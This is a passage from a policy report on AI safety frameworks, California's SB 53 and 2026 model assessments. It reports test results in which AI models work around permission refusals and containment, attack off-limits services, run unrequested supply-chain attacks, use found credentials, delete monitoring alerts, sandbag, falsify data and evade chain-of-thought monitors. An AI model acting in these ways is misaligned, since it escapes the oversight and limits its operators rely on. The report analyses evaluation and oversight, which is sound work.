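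xAI measured a propensity instead. Its framework of August 2025 used MASK, a test of honesty in which researchers first ask a model neutral questions to find out what it believes. They then put it under pressure to say something else, and count it as dishonest if it contradicts its own belief. xAI's acceptance criterion was a dishonesty rate below one in two.

xAI's acceptance criterion is numerical, which is rare for this risk, and an outsider could run the test to check it. But a model that lied in 49% of cases would pass. Even a perfect score would be weak evidence about whether the model would resist being shut down or copy itself to another server, because the test measures only lying under pressure, which is a small part of the risk.

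Meta's February 2025 framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but not loss of control. A large developer could hardly defend that omission under SB 53, because the act's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading control.

| Framework | How it treats loss of control | Threshold or measure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, July 2026 | As sabotage by misaligned systems in high-stakes settings | Capability, access and reliance, with no figures |
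| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework, December 2025 | Named, together with sabotage | Tiers of capability |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Related abilities are research categories | None for those abilities |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Named as one of four risks | Three risk tiers |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | As a model undermining human control | Two levels of reasoning capability |
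| xAI, August 2025 | Named | Propensity: dishonest in under half of MASK cases |
| Meta, February 2025 | Not covered | None |

At all of these companies, people inside the company decide whether a model has reached a threshold.

### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's voluntary policy was considerably stricter until February 2026. An earlier edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model only if its capabilities were far enough below the thresholds, or if it had passed one and the required safeguards were in place. Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable, which implied that it would pause if it couldn't put those measures in place. Version 3.0 removed the pledge when it took effect on 24 February 2026, less than two months after SB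 53 came into force.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Longer studies took so much time that more powerful models were available before the studies ended. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, a company acting alone might be unable to meet the requirements for the most capable models. The think tank RAND, for instance, considers the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

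Anthropic said it could have defined the later safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's intention. In the policy, Anthropic also argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

The ambiguity also affected the policy's rules on loss of control. Under the old policy, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had dealt with the risks from misaligned goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but acknowledged that ruling it out was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the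 model's sabotage risk anyway. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed both the threshold and the duty to write an affirmative case in version 3.0 of the policy.

*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports another justification for removing the consequence of crossing a threshold. Under the old policy, crossing one would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had done so. This is a serious problem with any threshold that a company judges for itself. But removing the consequence is only one way to solve it, and another would be to let someone outside the company decide whether a model has crossed the threshold.

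Williams and Freund also point out that the pledge was never as firm as many people thought. Since version 2, a footnote had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. They say the real change is that Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could relax them if others fell short, but now starts with weaker ones and strengthens them if others do the same or if it has a clear lead.

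They first reacted negatively to the new policy but came to see it more favourably, because they think it is better to be honest about constraints than to retain a promise nobody will follow. They still worry that dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will weaken their promises without offering anything in return.

They add that Anthropic, by its own logic, should push harder for regulation. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed US legislation that would cover loss of control and give an agency the authority to act. It also opposed overriding state laws unless the federal rules were at least as strong as the strongest measures it proposed.

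### Does enforcement make companies promise less?

SB 53 penalizes companies for breaking the commitments in their own safety frameworks, which gives them a reason to commit to little. Anthropic's rewrite of its framework so soon after the law took effect looks like a good example.

Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause is a weaker example than it looks, because the pledge was in the Responsible Scaling Policy. The company had already announced in December that this policy would stay voluntary and that a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, would serve for SB 53. That arrangement had greatly reduced any risk of a fine for failing to pause before Anthropic rewrote the policy. Some risk remained, because SB 53 also bans misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear, and a court might treat the two documents as parts of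 one framework. Anthropic did not mention legal liability among its reasons, but companies rarely do, so the omission is little evidence either way.

Anthropic also weakened its policy long before SB 53 could have given it a reason to. In October 2024, it turned its threshold for autonomous replication into a "checkpoint", which prompted more testing but no longer automatically triggered stricter safeguards. Anthropic said the abilities it had originally specified did not justify those safeguards.

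The separation into two documents is better evidence for the argument, because a company can now keep its more ambitious statements in a policy it calls voluntary and limit its legal framework to what it is sure it can do. When SB 53 was about to take effect, Anthropic said the law would ensure that transparency practices "can't be abandoned quietly". Anthropic abandoned its pause pledge openly and explained why at length, but SB 53 does not appear to have required this openness, because the pledge was outside the framework the company had published for the law.

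Other commitments became firmer in the same period. Anthropic's Risk Reports now cover some models that it uses only internally. If Anthropic determines that such a model poses significantly greater misalignment risks than those it has already analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. SB 53 requires developers only to send the state a confidential summary. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review and must approve the reviewers. The July version requires Anthropic to disclose when it has removed something from a public report. However, it also requires Anthropic to give the complete text to only 200 or more employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance.

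OpenAI is the clearest counterexample to the argument. In April 2025 it had no threshold for self-replication or undermining safeguards. After the EU Code required companies to include loss of control as a category and set tiers for it, OpenAI wrote a framework that has those tiers. Companies usually promise more about a risk when they can't leave it out. The stronger monitoring OpenAI introduced in August seems to be more a response to the Hugging Face incident and Astra's hacking ability than to any law.

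The EU Code may also make these promises more alike. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* is a draft written for an imaginary developer and based mainly on the Code. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, put it in the public domain, so any company can copy its wording. This would probably help a small developer with little or no safety staff, but a company that could have written something stricter has less reason to do so.

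Outside scoring can't yet show whether enforcement weakens developers' promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded frameworks in 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its framework and OpenAI published its compliance document. A fair test would grade the same companies again by the same criteria, and grade their legal frameworks separately from their voluntary policies. If enforcement weakens promises, the legal frameworks should score increasingly below the voluntary policies over time.

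## What two model assessments of 2026 could and could not show

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published an assessment of a new leading model. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Claude Opus 5.5 as "low". OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra was better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but harder to monitor. Outsiders tested both models before release, and both companies published a good deal of evidence. But no test can yet measure the probability that people will lose control of a model, so each company had to use judgment to draw its conclusion from the evidence.

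### Claude Opus 5.5: from test scores to "low"

Anthropic's most comprehensive alignment test is an automated behavioural audit, which puts a model through simulated scenarios to check for bad conduct. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, reports that the audit used roughly 2,000 scenarios and that Opus 5.5 did better than recent Claude models on nearly every measure. Anthropic (2026) reports in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* that it also broadened its alignment tests to cover longer tasks, scenarios modelled on real incidents, and impossible tasks. Impossible tasks are a sensible addition, because a model is under the most pressure to cheat or exceed its limits when it can't succeed honestly.

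In another test, Opus 5.5 tried to get around its containment limits about 85% less often than Claude Opus 5 or Claude Mythos 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). Interpreting this figure requires a base rate, because a fall from 20 attempts to 3 is an 85% reduction whether there were 100 runs or 100,000. Anthropic said that every attempt was of low severity and that the model reported each one itself. That is reassuring if the testers would also have caught attempts the model did not report.

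METR (2026), an evaluation by the nonprofit of the same name, assessed whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. METR had access to the model for ten business days and used five tasks. It did not try to assess the model's alignment or verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. METR worked without pay. It drafted the summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR signed off on it. The evaluation bears on loss of control only indirectly, because a model that can't do much research alone has fewer chances to sabotage that research.

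None of these results produces the rating "low". In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, the company writes that its overall assessment "remains" low, as set out in its August risk report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) reaches that rating through a chain of eight claims:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm unnoticed.
2. The expected harm from misalignment that Anthropic already knows about is low.
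3. It is very unlikely that a model is severely misaligned throughout its behaviour without Anthropic knowing.
4. The expected harm from severe, unknown misalignment that appears only in some contexts is low.
5. If known or context-dependent misalignment threatened a catastrophe, safeguards would be likely to mitigate the harm.
6. If unknown, pervasive misalignment did so, mitigation would be "somewhat likely".
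7. Anthropic has considered the threats thoroughly enough.
8. The risk that someone deliberately engineers a misaligned model is low.

In the sixth claim, Anthropic admits it has only modest confidence that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if a model were severely misaligned throughout and nobody knew. The rating therefore depends heavily on the third claim, that no such model exists.

Anthropic supports the third claim with four arguments. It considers hidden, pervasive misalignment "unlikely" given its experience with earlier models and, separately, given its alignment assessment. It considers such misalignment "somewhat unlikely" given its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial and, separately, given how it trained the models in question. It concludes from all four that such misalignment is "very unlikely".

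Combining arguments in this way is legitimate if they are independent. Suppose an assessor initially puts the chance that a model is severely misaligned at 20%, then gets two reassuring results, each five times as likely if the model is not severely misaligned as if it is. If the results are independent, the chance falls to about 1%. If both would look reassuring whenever a model behaved well under observation, the second adds nothing to the first, and the chance falls only to about 5%. Experience with earlier models and a new alignment assessment could share this weakness.

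Anthropic acknowledges the problem. Among other limitations, it says that evaluation awareness may be more common and covert capabilities stronger than it believes, that capabilities and propensities may change suddenly with scale, and that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than expected. Each of these, if true, would weaken at least one of the eight claims. The report also includes a review of the risk assessment by Claude. This review may have found mistakes, but it is hardly an independent check, since the assessment is of Claude models.

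The report also predates Opus 5.5. It concentrates on Mythos 5 and "Model 2". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Model 2 is an internal model that appears to be more powerful than Mythos, and Anthropic does not plan to release it. To apply the report's conclusion to Opus 5.5, Anthropic had to judge that the newer model was similar enough in relevant ways. Anthropic often makes such comparisons in its assessments. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July, it noted that it had assessed Claude Fable 5, its most capable general-access model, as posing very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new concerning alignment properties.

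Three weeks later, Anthropic had raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic deserves some credit for changing its rating, but it did so in response to incidents that its alignment tests were supposed to help it foresee. Neither rating has a number attached, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic now thinks the risk is twice or fifty times as high as before.

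An outsider can examine this kind of reasoning in addition to running tests. In March, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, based on an unredacted copy. METR also reviewed a revised version that Anthropic sent later. Such a review comes much closer to checking a rating of "low" than five research tasks do.

### GPT-6 Astra: better than the last model

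OpenAI's case for Astra is mostly a comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, calls Astra "a significant step forward in model alignment". The numbers behind this are in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and most of them are impressive:

| What the model did in the test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around a second model that had refused permission for an action | 5% | 0% |
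| Tried to work around a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked an off-limits service during very hard hacking tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions left on a message board for agents | 52% | 0% |
| Caused unintended outcomes in simulated office work, with the default rules on asking for confirmation | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Received a serious misalignment flag in simulated coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |

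The results for refused permissions and warnings are particularly useful because OpenAI built both tests after it had finished training Astra, so the model could not have been trained on them. OpenAI developed the hacking test after the Hugging Face incident and says it did not build training environments for it, although Astra's training did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in general. The results of these tests are therefore some evidence that Astra's better conduct carries over to new situations.

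The simulated coding work comes closest to measuring everyday behaviour. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its own staff's use of Codex, its coding agent, and had both models rewrite the last turn of each conversation. Another model simulated the software tools' responses. A monitor then rated the models' conduct from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers conduct that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking or disabling a monitoring system. Astra received 34 flags at this level and Sol 73.

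If the flags are independent, that gap is nearly four standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it. But at a rate of 0.063%, a model that does a million such tasks a day would still receive about 630 serious flags a day. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and the model found a service's secret credential and used it to read Slack messages without asking. Astra also received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials. OpenAI attributes most misalignment in coding to overeagerness and to a habit of assuming that anything not clearly forbidden is allowed. This behavior means that people cannot reliably direct the model, although it is far less serious than a plan to escape.

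Neither model received a flag at level 4, which covers conduct that is part of a broader misaligned plan. By the same arithmetic as for clean test runs, finding no cases in 54,218 tasks is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as about 1 in 18,000. At a million tasks a day, that would be about 55 cases a day. This limit holds only if the monitor would recognise such a plan.

On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI revised the alignment section to emphasise that seeing no failures in testing does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. The revision improved the section, but it still gives no failure rate at which OpenAI would have held Astra back, so the comparison can show that Astra is better than the previous model but not that it is good enough to release.

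### When a model's written reasoning is less reliable

OpenAI also reports that Astra is clearly harder to monitor than Sol. The company's monitors read a model's chain of thought along with its actions, and Astra's chain of thought is less likely to contain signs of misbehaviour. Astra also has more control over what it writes there and can do more without written reasoning. When testers told it to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no evidence that the model hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and stresses that most of the worrying results come from tests in which people told the model to evade its monitors.

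A monitor can detect some bad conduct without reading a model's reasoning, such as an agent deleting a database. Sandbagging is harder to catch because deliberately poor research looks the same as an honest failure. OpenAI expects that if the trend continues in future models, it will soon have "significantly reduced confidence" in its current systems' ability to detect many kinds of misalignment.

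The decline in monitorability also affects OpenAI's evidence that Astra is better aligned. In the simulated coding work, OpenAI identified misalignment by judging the chain of thought. A model whose reasoning reveals less could receive fewer flags even if it behaved no better, so some of the fall from 73 to 34 might be due to the monitor detecting less. This probably doesn't explain most of the improvement, because Astra also did much better in tests that judged its actions, such as whether it attacked the off-limits service. Still, the simulation is weaker evidence than its 54,218 tasks suggest.

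OpenAI released the model anyway, with misalignment monitoring on all external use that involves tools. It explained that it considers a model's underlying alignment the main protection and monitoring an additional layer, and that its tests showed that Astra respected restrictions more. The decision is defensible, but monitoring is also one of the main ways to find out whether the tests were right.

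Several safety experts also worried about Astra's use of looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers of a model repeatedly and so may let it do more of its thinking without writing it down. The experts mainly feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could follow how models reason (Fortune, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead an industry-wide standard on monitorability. OpenAI is quite confident that the architecture did not cause Astra's greater control over its written reasoning, but has not yet found what did.

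### How often models notice the test

In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% during an OpenAI training run. Measurements of Astra a year later vary widely with the test. In the simulated coding work, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. In Apollo's own tests at high reasoning effort, the figure was 41.1% for Astra and 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the highest effort, Astra's figure was 50.6%.

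These percentages cannot be put on one trend line, because the tests differ in how realistic they are. They also include only the awareness that a model writes down, so the true rate could be much higher than the measured one for a model with more control over its written reasoning.

Apollo tested a near-final version of Astra for strategic deception and sabotage in six environments over three days. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs (17 of 10,000), compared with 36% (36 of 100) for Sol. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour did not provide substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because the model's evaluation awareness was high and the testing period was short. It had reached a similar conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6. The EU Code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests, but more time alone would not have solved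 the problem of evaluation awareness.

OpenAI replies that Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol when it left out every coding task in which either model had shown awareness. It also had a judge model try to pick the real trajectory from pairs of real and simulated ones. The judge picked Astra's simulated version 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart. Both results suggest that the simulation is fairly realistic, at least for ordinary coding. They are weaker evidence of realism in rare, high-stakes situations, which are much harder to simulate convincingly and matter more for loss of control.

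Evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. A model might attack a target only because it has correctly concluded that the target is fake. Such a model could still do harm if it mistook a real target for a fake one. In earlier security incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before exceeding their limits.

### What the UK AI Security Institute found

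The UK AI Security Institute had this difficulty in mind when it tested whether Astra would stay within its assignment or go after targets on the internet. It simulated hard cybersecurity evaluations in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to be on by accident. Other language models simulated every response, so Astra could not reach any real system.

According to the institute's findings in OpenAI's system card, Astra carried out malicious actions in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. These included supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker corrupts software that other people rely on. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra carried out malicious actions in 2 of 500 runs. Astra frequently considered in its reasoning what it was allowed to do, and often went ahead regardless. It also often asked the user for permission but sometimes proceeded after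 receiving only automated messages.

The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reported a later, worse result on 28 September. With OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, a pre-release version of Astra had completed an unrequested supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate evidently depends heavily on the setup, since a clearer instruction had almost eliminated the behaviour in the earlier version. Neither 12% nor 29.2% is therefore an estimate of how Astra behaves in real use.

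The comparison between the two models is more informative than either rate. In OpenAI's own hacking test, Sol attacked an off-limits service in more than half of runs and Astra never did. In the institute's test, which presents a similar opportunity in a different setting, Astra did so more than four times as often as Sol. Astra's higher rate there could partly come from greater capability, since a stronger model completes more of the attacks it begins. Even so, the result counts against a general claim that Astra stays within its authorised scope better than Sol does, and OpenAI's published tests alone would not have revealed this.

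The institute found Astra worse in some ways, but in a simulated AI company it found no case of the model sabotaging safety research unprompted. It warned that it had tested only a narrow range of behaviour and was still studying how much Astra's suspicion that it was in a simulation affected what it did. The institute's main contribution was a test that OpenAI had not designed, based on a kind of attack that models had recently carried out against real open-source projects.

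OpenAI let the institute test its model and published the institute's first findings, including unfavourable ones. SB 53 does not require this kind of outside testing, so a less open company could lawfully have released the same model with only its own table. The EU Code normally requires outside evaluators, but the comparison with Sol became public 25 days after OpenAI began releasing Astra.

### The model OpenAI did not release

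OpenAI's next decision is good evidence in favour of self-assessment. It shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI gave up a product launch because of its own test results, which is what lawmakers hope a developer will do under these laws. It had also accepted delays in August, when it kept a significant number of Astra workloads paused until they met a stricter security standard.

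No law appears to have required the decision independently of OpenAI's own judgment. SB 53 does not itself require developers to stop, so it could have required OpenAI to hold the model back only if the company's framework already required it. OpenAI applies the risk process in its Frontier Governance Framework to models it has deployed externally, and to internal use only in some cases, where a model might circumvent oversight. Its older Preparedness Framework covers internal safeguards in more detail, but OpenAI (2026) says that document includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements. New York's RAISE Act had not taken effect, and as amended it sets no limit on risk.

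The EU Code comes closest to preventing a release, because a signatory that finds a model's risks unacceptable must withhold the model as necessary. OpenAI signed the Code, so if it had found GPT-6.1 Astra's risks unacceptable and released the model in Europe anyway, it would have broken its commitment and perhaps Article 55 as well. But the duty to withhold would have applied only if OpenAI itself made that finding, under criteria it had chosen. If OpenAI had decided that the model could acceptably go beyond its scope on occasion, the Commission would have had to show that the criteria or the assessment were inadequate, probably after the release.

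It is also hard to tell what OpenAI considered safe enough. The UK institute found that the Astra it released also did not reliably stay within scope. GPT-6.1 Astra may have been much worse, or OpenAI may have become more cautious after another month of incidents. Comparing the two models would reveal more about OpenAI's real acceptance criterion than either framework does, but SB 53 requires no public report on a model that stays inside the company. The public therefore has detailed results for the model that OpenAI considered safe enough and almost none for the one it didn't.

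Shelving a model's release doesn't necessarily end the risk of losing control of it. The company can keep using the model for its own research, and Anthropic's risk report treats internal use as the more likely source of a catastrophe.

### A safety case before training continues

In the same month, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to make a safety case before a frontier training run continues. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* explains that safety cases come from safety-critical industries. Whoever makes the case states a main claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and attaches evidence to each, so that a critic can point to the step that fails. Anthropic's eight claims already have roughly this form.

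*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had applied the idea to development, including training and fine-tuning, as well as deployment. Covering development helps with loss of control mainly because of timing. A model with tools could escape during training, but all the tests of Opus 5.5 and Astra described here informed decisions about models that already existed.

A safety case is also harder to write for the next month of training than for a release, because it has to cover a model that doesn't exist yet. It can't draw on tests of the finished model, so it needs to rely more on containment and on rules for stopping. A developer who claims that no version of a model will get out of its training environment over the next 30 days might support this with attempts by hired experts to break out, tests of the latest saved version every few days, and evidence that staff can halt the run within minutes.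 The developer should also state in advance what would defeat the claim, such as a saved version that does far better at hacking than forecast, and stop training if that happens.

Nearly any safety case would include monitoring, and OpenAI's own results show that monitoring is getting weaker. Because reading the chain of thought might not reveal a problem, a safety case for a successor to Astra would have to show how often monitors catch misbehaviour in that model, or rely on barriers that work even when monitors miss it.

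A safety case requirement would make the developer give a good argument before continuing, whereas SB 53 lets it continue unless its own framework forbids it. The EU Code already asks signatories to justify proceeding, but mostly at release. How much the requirement would achieve depends on who decides whether the safety case is good enough. If the developer's own executives decide, they will be judging claims like "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely", much as they do now. An outside assessor with the power to reject the safety case could ask for better evidence while the training run is still paused.

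## The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint: a developer interprets its own framework

SB 53 requires developers to follow safety frameworks they wrote themselves, so someone has to decide what a framework means when its wording is unclear. A dispute over this arose within six weeks of the act taking effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that by 10 February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had publicly accused the company of breaking the law. The group said that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards against misalignment for a model this good at hacking, and that OpenAI did not appear to have them in place. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous".

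### One row of a table

For each danger it tracks, OpenAI lists a capability threshold, the associated risk and the safeguards it will require. In the row for High cyber capability, the safeguards column includes protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" but doesn't mention autonomy.

The risk column describes a model that could get past OpenAI's sandboxes or monitoring and so weaken the company's control over every other risk. The model would have this ability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which OpenAI defines as being able to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

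The Midas Project interprets the framework as requiring the safeguards once OpenAI treats a model as High and uses it widely inside the company, while OpenAI interprets it as requiring them only if the model also has long-range autonomy. Similarly, a factory's rules might describe solvents as dangerous "in conjunction with open flames" and, in the next column, require sprinklers wherever staff store solvents. A manager whose storeroom has no flames could argue that sprinklers would be pointless there, but the rule as written would still require them.

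OpenAI's reading fits the clause's purpose. Under the framework, safeguards are "guidelines," and staff should choose them by working out how a risk could plausibly arise. If a risk can arise only from an autonomous model, safeguards against it do little for a model that isn't autonomous.

However, the framework's wording better supports the Midas Project's reading. OpenAI put other conditions, such as "for external deployment", in the safeguards column and could have put autonomy there. A separate row on long-range autonomy already calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High in any category. If that row applies only to autonomous models, the cyber clause adds very little under OpenAI's reading. An appendix also lists "lack of autonomous capability" among the claims OpenAI can use to show that its safeguards are sufficient. Low autonomy would then be one way to meet the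 requirement, but OpenAI treats it as a reason the requirement never applied.

The 2025 critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had read the clause the same way before the dispute over this model, though it qualified its reading with "probably". The watchdog's reading is better, but the clause should be clearer.

### Who has to prove what

The choice between the readings matters because OpenAI had no good way to measure long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledges in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it lacks robust tests and thresholds for this ability and relies on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks.

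If low autonomy is a way to meet the requirement, OpenAI has to show that the model cannot act autonomously, which its tests could not establish. If low autonomy instead removes the requirement, OpenAI can proceed as long as the model hasn't demonstrated autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate" autonomy on the substitute tests, and that internal experts had confirmed this.

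OpenAI was more cautious about hacking than about long-range autonomy. It had no definitive evidence that the model was High in cyber capability but treated it as High because it couldn't rule this out. It couldn't rule out long-range autonomy either, yet proceeded as if the model lacked it. The two abilities also overlap, since a model can qualify as High if it can automate complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

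The evidence on autonomy was mixed. In simulated networks, the model completed 12 of 15 attack scenarios at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 8 for its predecessor. OpenAI took this to suggest "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one scenario, the model had triggered so many alerts that the system stopped it from finishing. The model then found a key in a log, used it to enter the alert system, deleted the alerts and completed the task. This shows that the model could disable a monitor, but it shows little about the model's propensity to do so, because the scenario called for evading defences. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also saw the model make progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours of work.

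On the other side, the security company Irregular found that the model solved none of the challenges in a test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. In Irregular's other tests, it often gave up or asked for hints, against its instructions. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for autonomous work. The evidence gave a fair assessor reason to doubt that GPT-5.3-Codex could run a long attack alone, but did not establish that it couldn't.

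### The safeguards in place

Most of OpenAI's safeguards addressed misuse by customers. The company trained the model to refuse harmful requests, ran a two-stage monitor on conversations, and could demand proof of identity or suspend an account. These are serious measures, but the UK AI Security Institute took only about ten hours to find a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around the restrictions) that worked across many harmful requests.

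OpenAI had a system that checked its staff's use of Codex for misalignment after the fact. The company thought the results suggested the model had a low propensity for misalignment. But it acknowledged in the system card that such a review cannot prevent harm in a way that would be "adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks".

Apollo Research's tests, which OpenAI summarised in the same document, give some support to the claim about propensity. Apollo found low rates of covert deception, but the model sometimes deliberately underperformed on science questions, and in some cases its reasoning mentioned "optimizing for survival". The model was also better at sabotage when told to attempt it, scoring 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. Apollo warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments that depend mainly on what a model is unable to do. OpenAI had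 used that kind of argument to explain why it did not need the safeguards.

If the Midas Project reads the clause correctly, OpenAI's admission about its monitoring makes a breach hard to deny. OpenAI could still argue that its internal use was not "large-scale", a term the framework doesn't define, or that evidence of good behaviour met the requirement. OpenAI published the admission voluntarily, and a watchdog would have had less evidence to quote against a company that described its monitoring as "robust".

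### Whose reading counts

Before interpreting the disputed clause, a court would have to decide whether the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's framework under SB 53 in February. Nolan treated its commitments as legally binding. In May, OpenAI designated its new Frontier Governance Framework as the one that meets SB 53. But the act had required a published framework since 1 January, so unless OpenAI had published another by February, it would struggle to argue that the act didn't cover the older document.

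Section 22757.12 of California's Business and Professions Code requires a large developer to "comply with" its framework but does not settle who interprets it. If the company's intention governed, the duty would mean very little, because a company could nearly always claim to have meant whatever it did. A better test would be how an informed outsider would understand the text, since companies have to publish their frameworks so that outsiders can rely on them. Courts often apply a similar rule in contract law, reading an unclear term against the party that wrote it.

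A court might hesitate to apply that rule here, because people should have fair warning of what the law will punish. That objection is good when the state wrote the unclear text, but OpenAI wrote its own framework and could have corrected it before using the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, said the relevant documents did not look ambiguous to him. The attorney general would probably have a reasonable but uncertain case.

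A company could try to avoid the problem by giving itself the final say on what its framework means. OpenAI already does this in part. When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, its Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision, and the company's leadership appoints that group's members. Section 22757.12 does not expressly stop a company from giving such a group final authority to interpret every other clause. A judge might refuse to defer to the group, but would have to base that refusal on the act's general purpose.

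#### A later clarification

On the day of release, OpenAI said in a note added to the system card that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous. The company said it had always meant the safeguards to apply only when a model also had long-range autonomy, and it promised to make this clearer in future versions.

The note probably could not cure a breach. If it only restates what the clause already meant, there was no breach. If it changes the meaning, it came too late to cover any earlier large-scale internal use, and OpenAI's staff had presumably been using the model before customers got it. The note also did not amend the framework, because it left the text unchanged, and California requires the company to publish the modified framework itself after a material change. Section 22757.12 has no grace period for correcting a violation, though a prompt correction might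 reduce the penalty, which depends on severity.

#### The good-faith exception

OpenAI may have sincerely believed that it was following its framework, but SB 53's good-faith exception appears not to excuse a failure to follow it. The exception begins "This subdivision", and that subdivision covers only false or misleading statements. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also described the exception as a limit on the ban on such statements.

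The exception could therefore protect OpenAI's claim to be "confident in our compliance", if that claim was reasonable. It would not excuse a company's failure to put promised safeguards in place, even if the company had honestly misread its own framework.

The wording would have mattered less under the EU Code, because even if OpenAI had won the argument about this clause, it would still have had to explain to the AI Office why after-the-fact monitoring was enough. But the Commission could not enforce that duty until August 2026.

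### Enforcement so far

When Nolan asked about the complaint in February, the California attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including those on AI safety, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. As of 5 December 2026, no penalty action under SB 53 against any company is publicly known. Bonta's November lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack relies on older laws, and the Midas Project's later complaint about missing risk tiers has not led to any known penalty either.

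The absence of a case does not show that OpenAI complied. The attorney general may have accepted OpenAI's reading, may have thought the case too uncertain to pursue for at most $1 million per violation, or may still be investigating. Without a case, other developers have no official answer on how to read their own frameworks. The Midas Project cannot use SB 53 to get that answer itself, because only the attorney general can seek the penalty.

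It is still an achievement for SB 53 that an outside group could identify a specific clause and allege a breach within five days of a release. The Midas Project needed only two documents that OpenAI had published. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because the act requires so little. His criticism is fair, but OpenAI's promise was unclear enough to give it a defence.

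### The same argument in July

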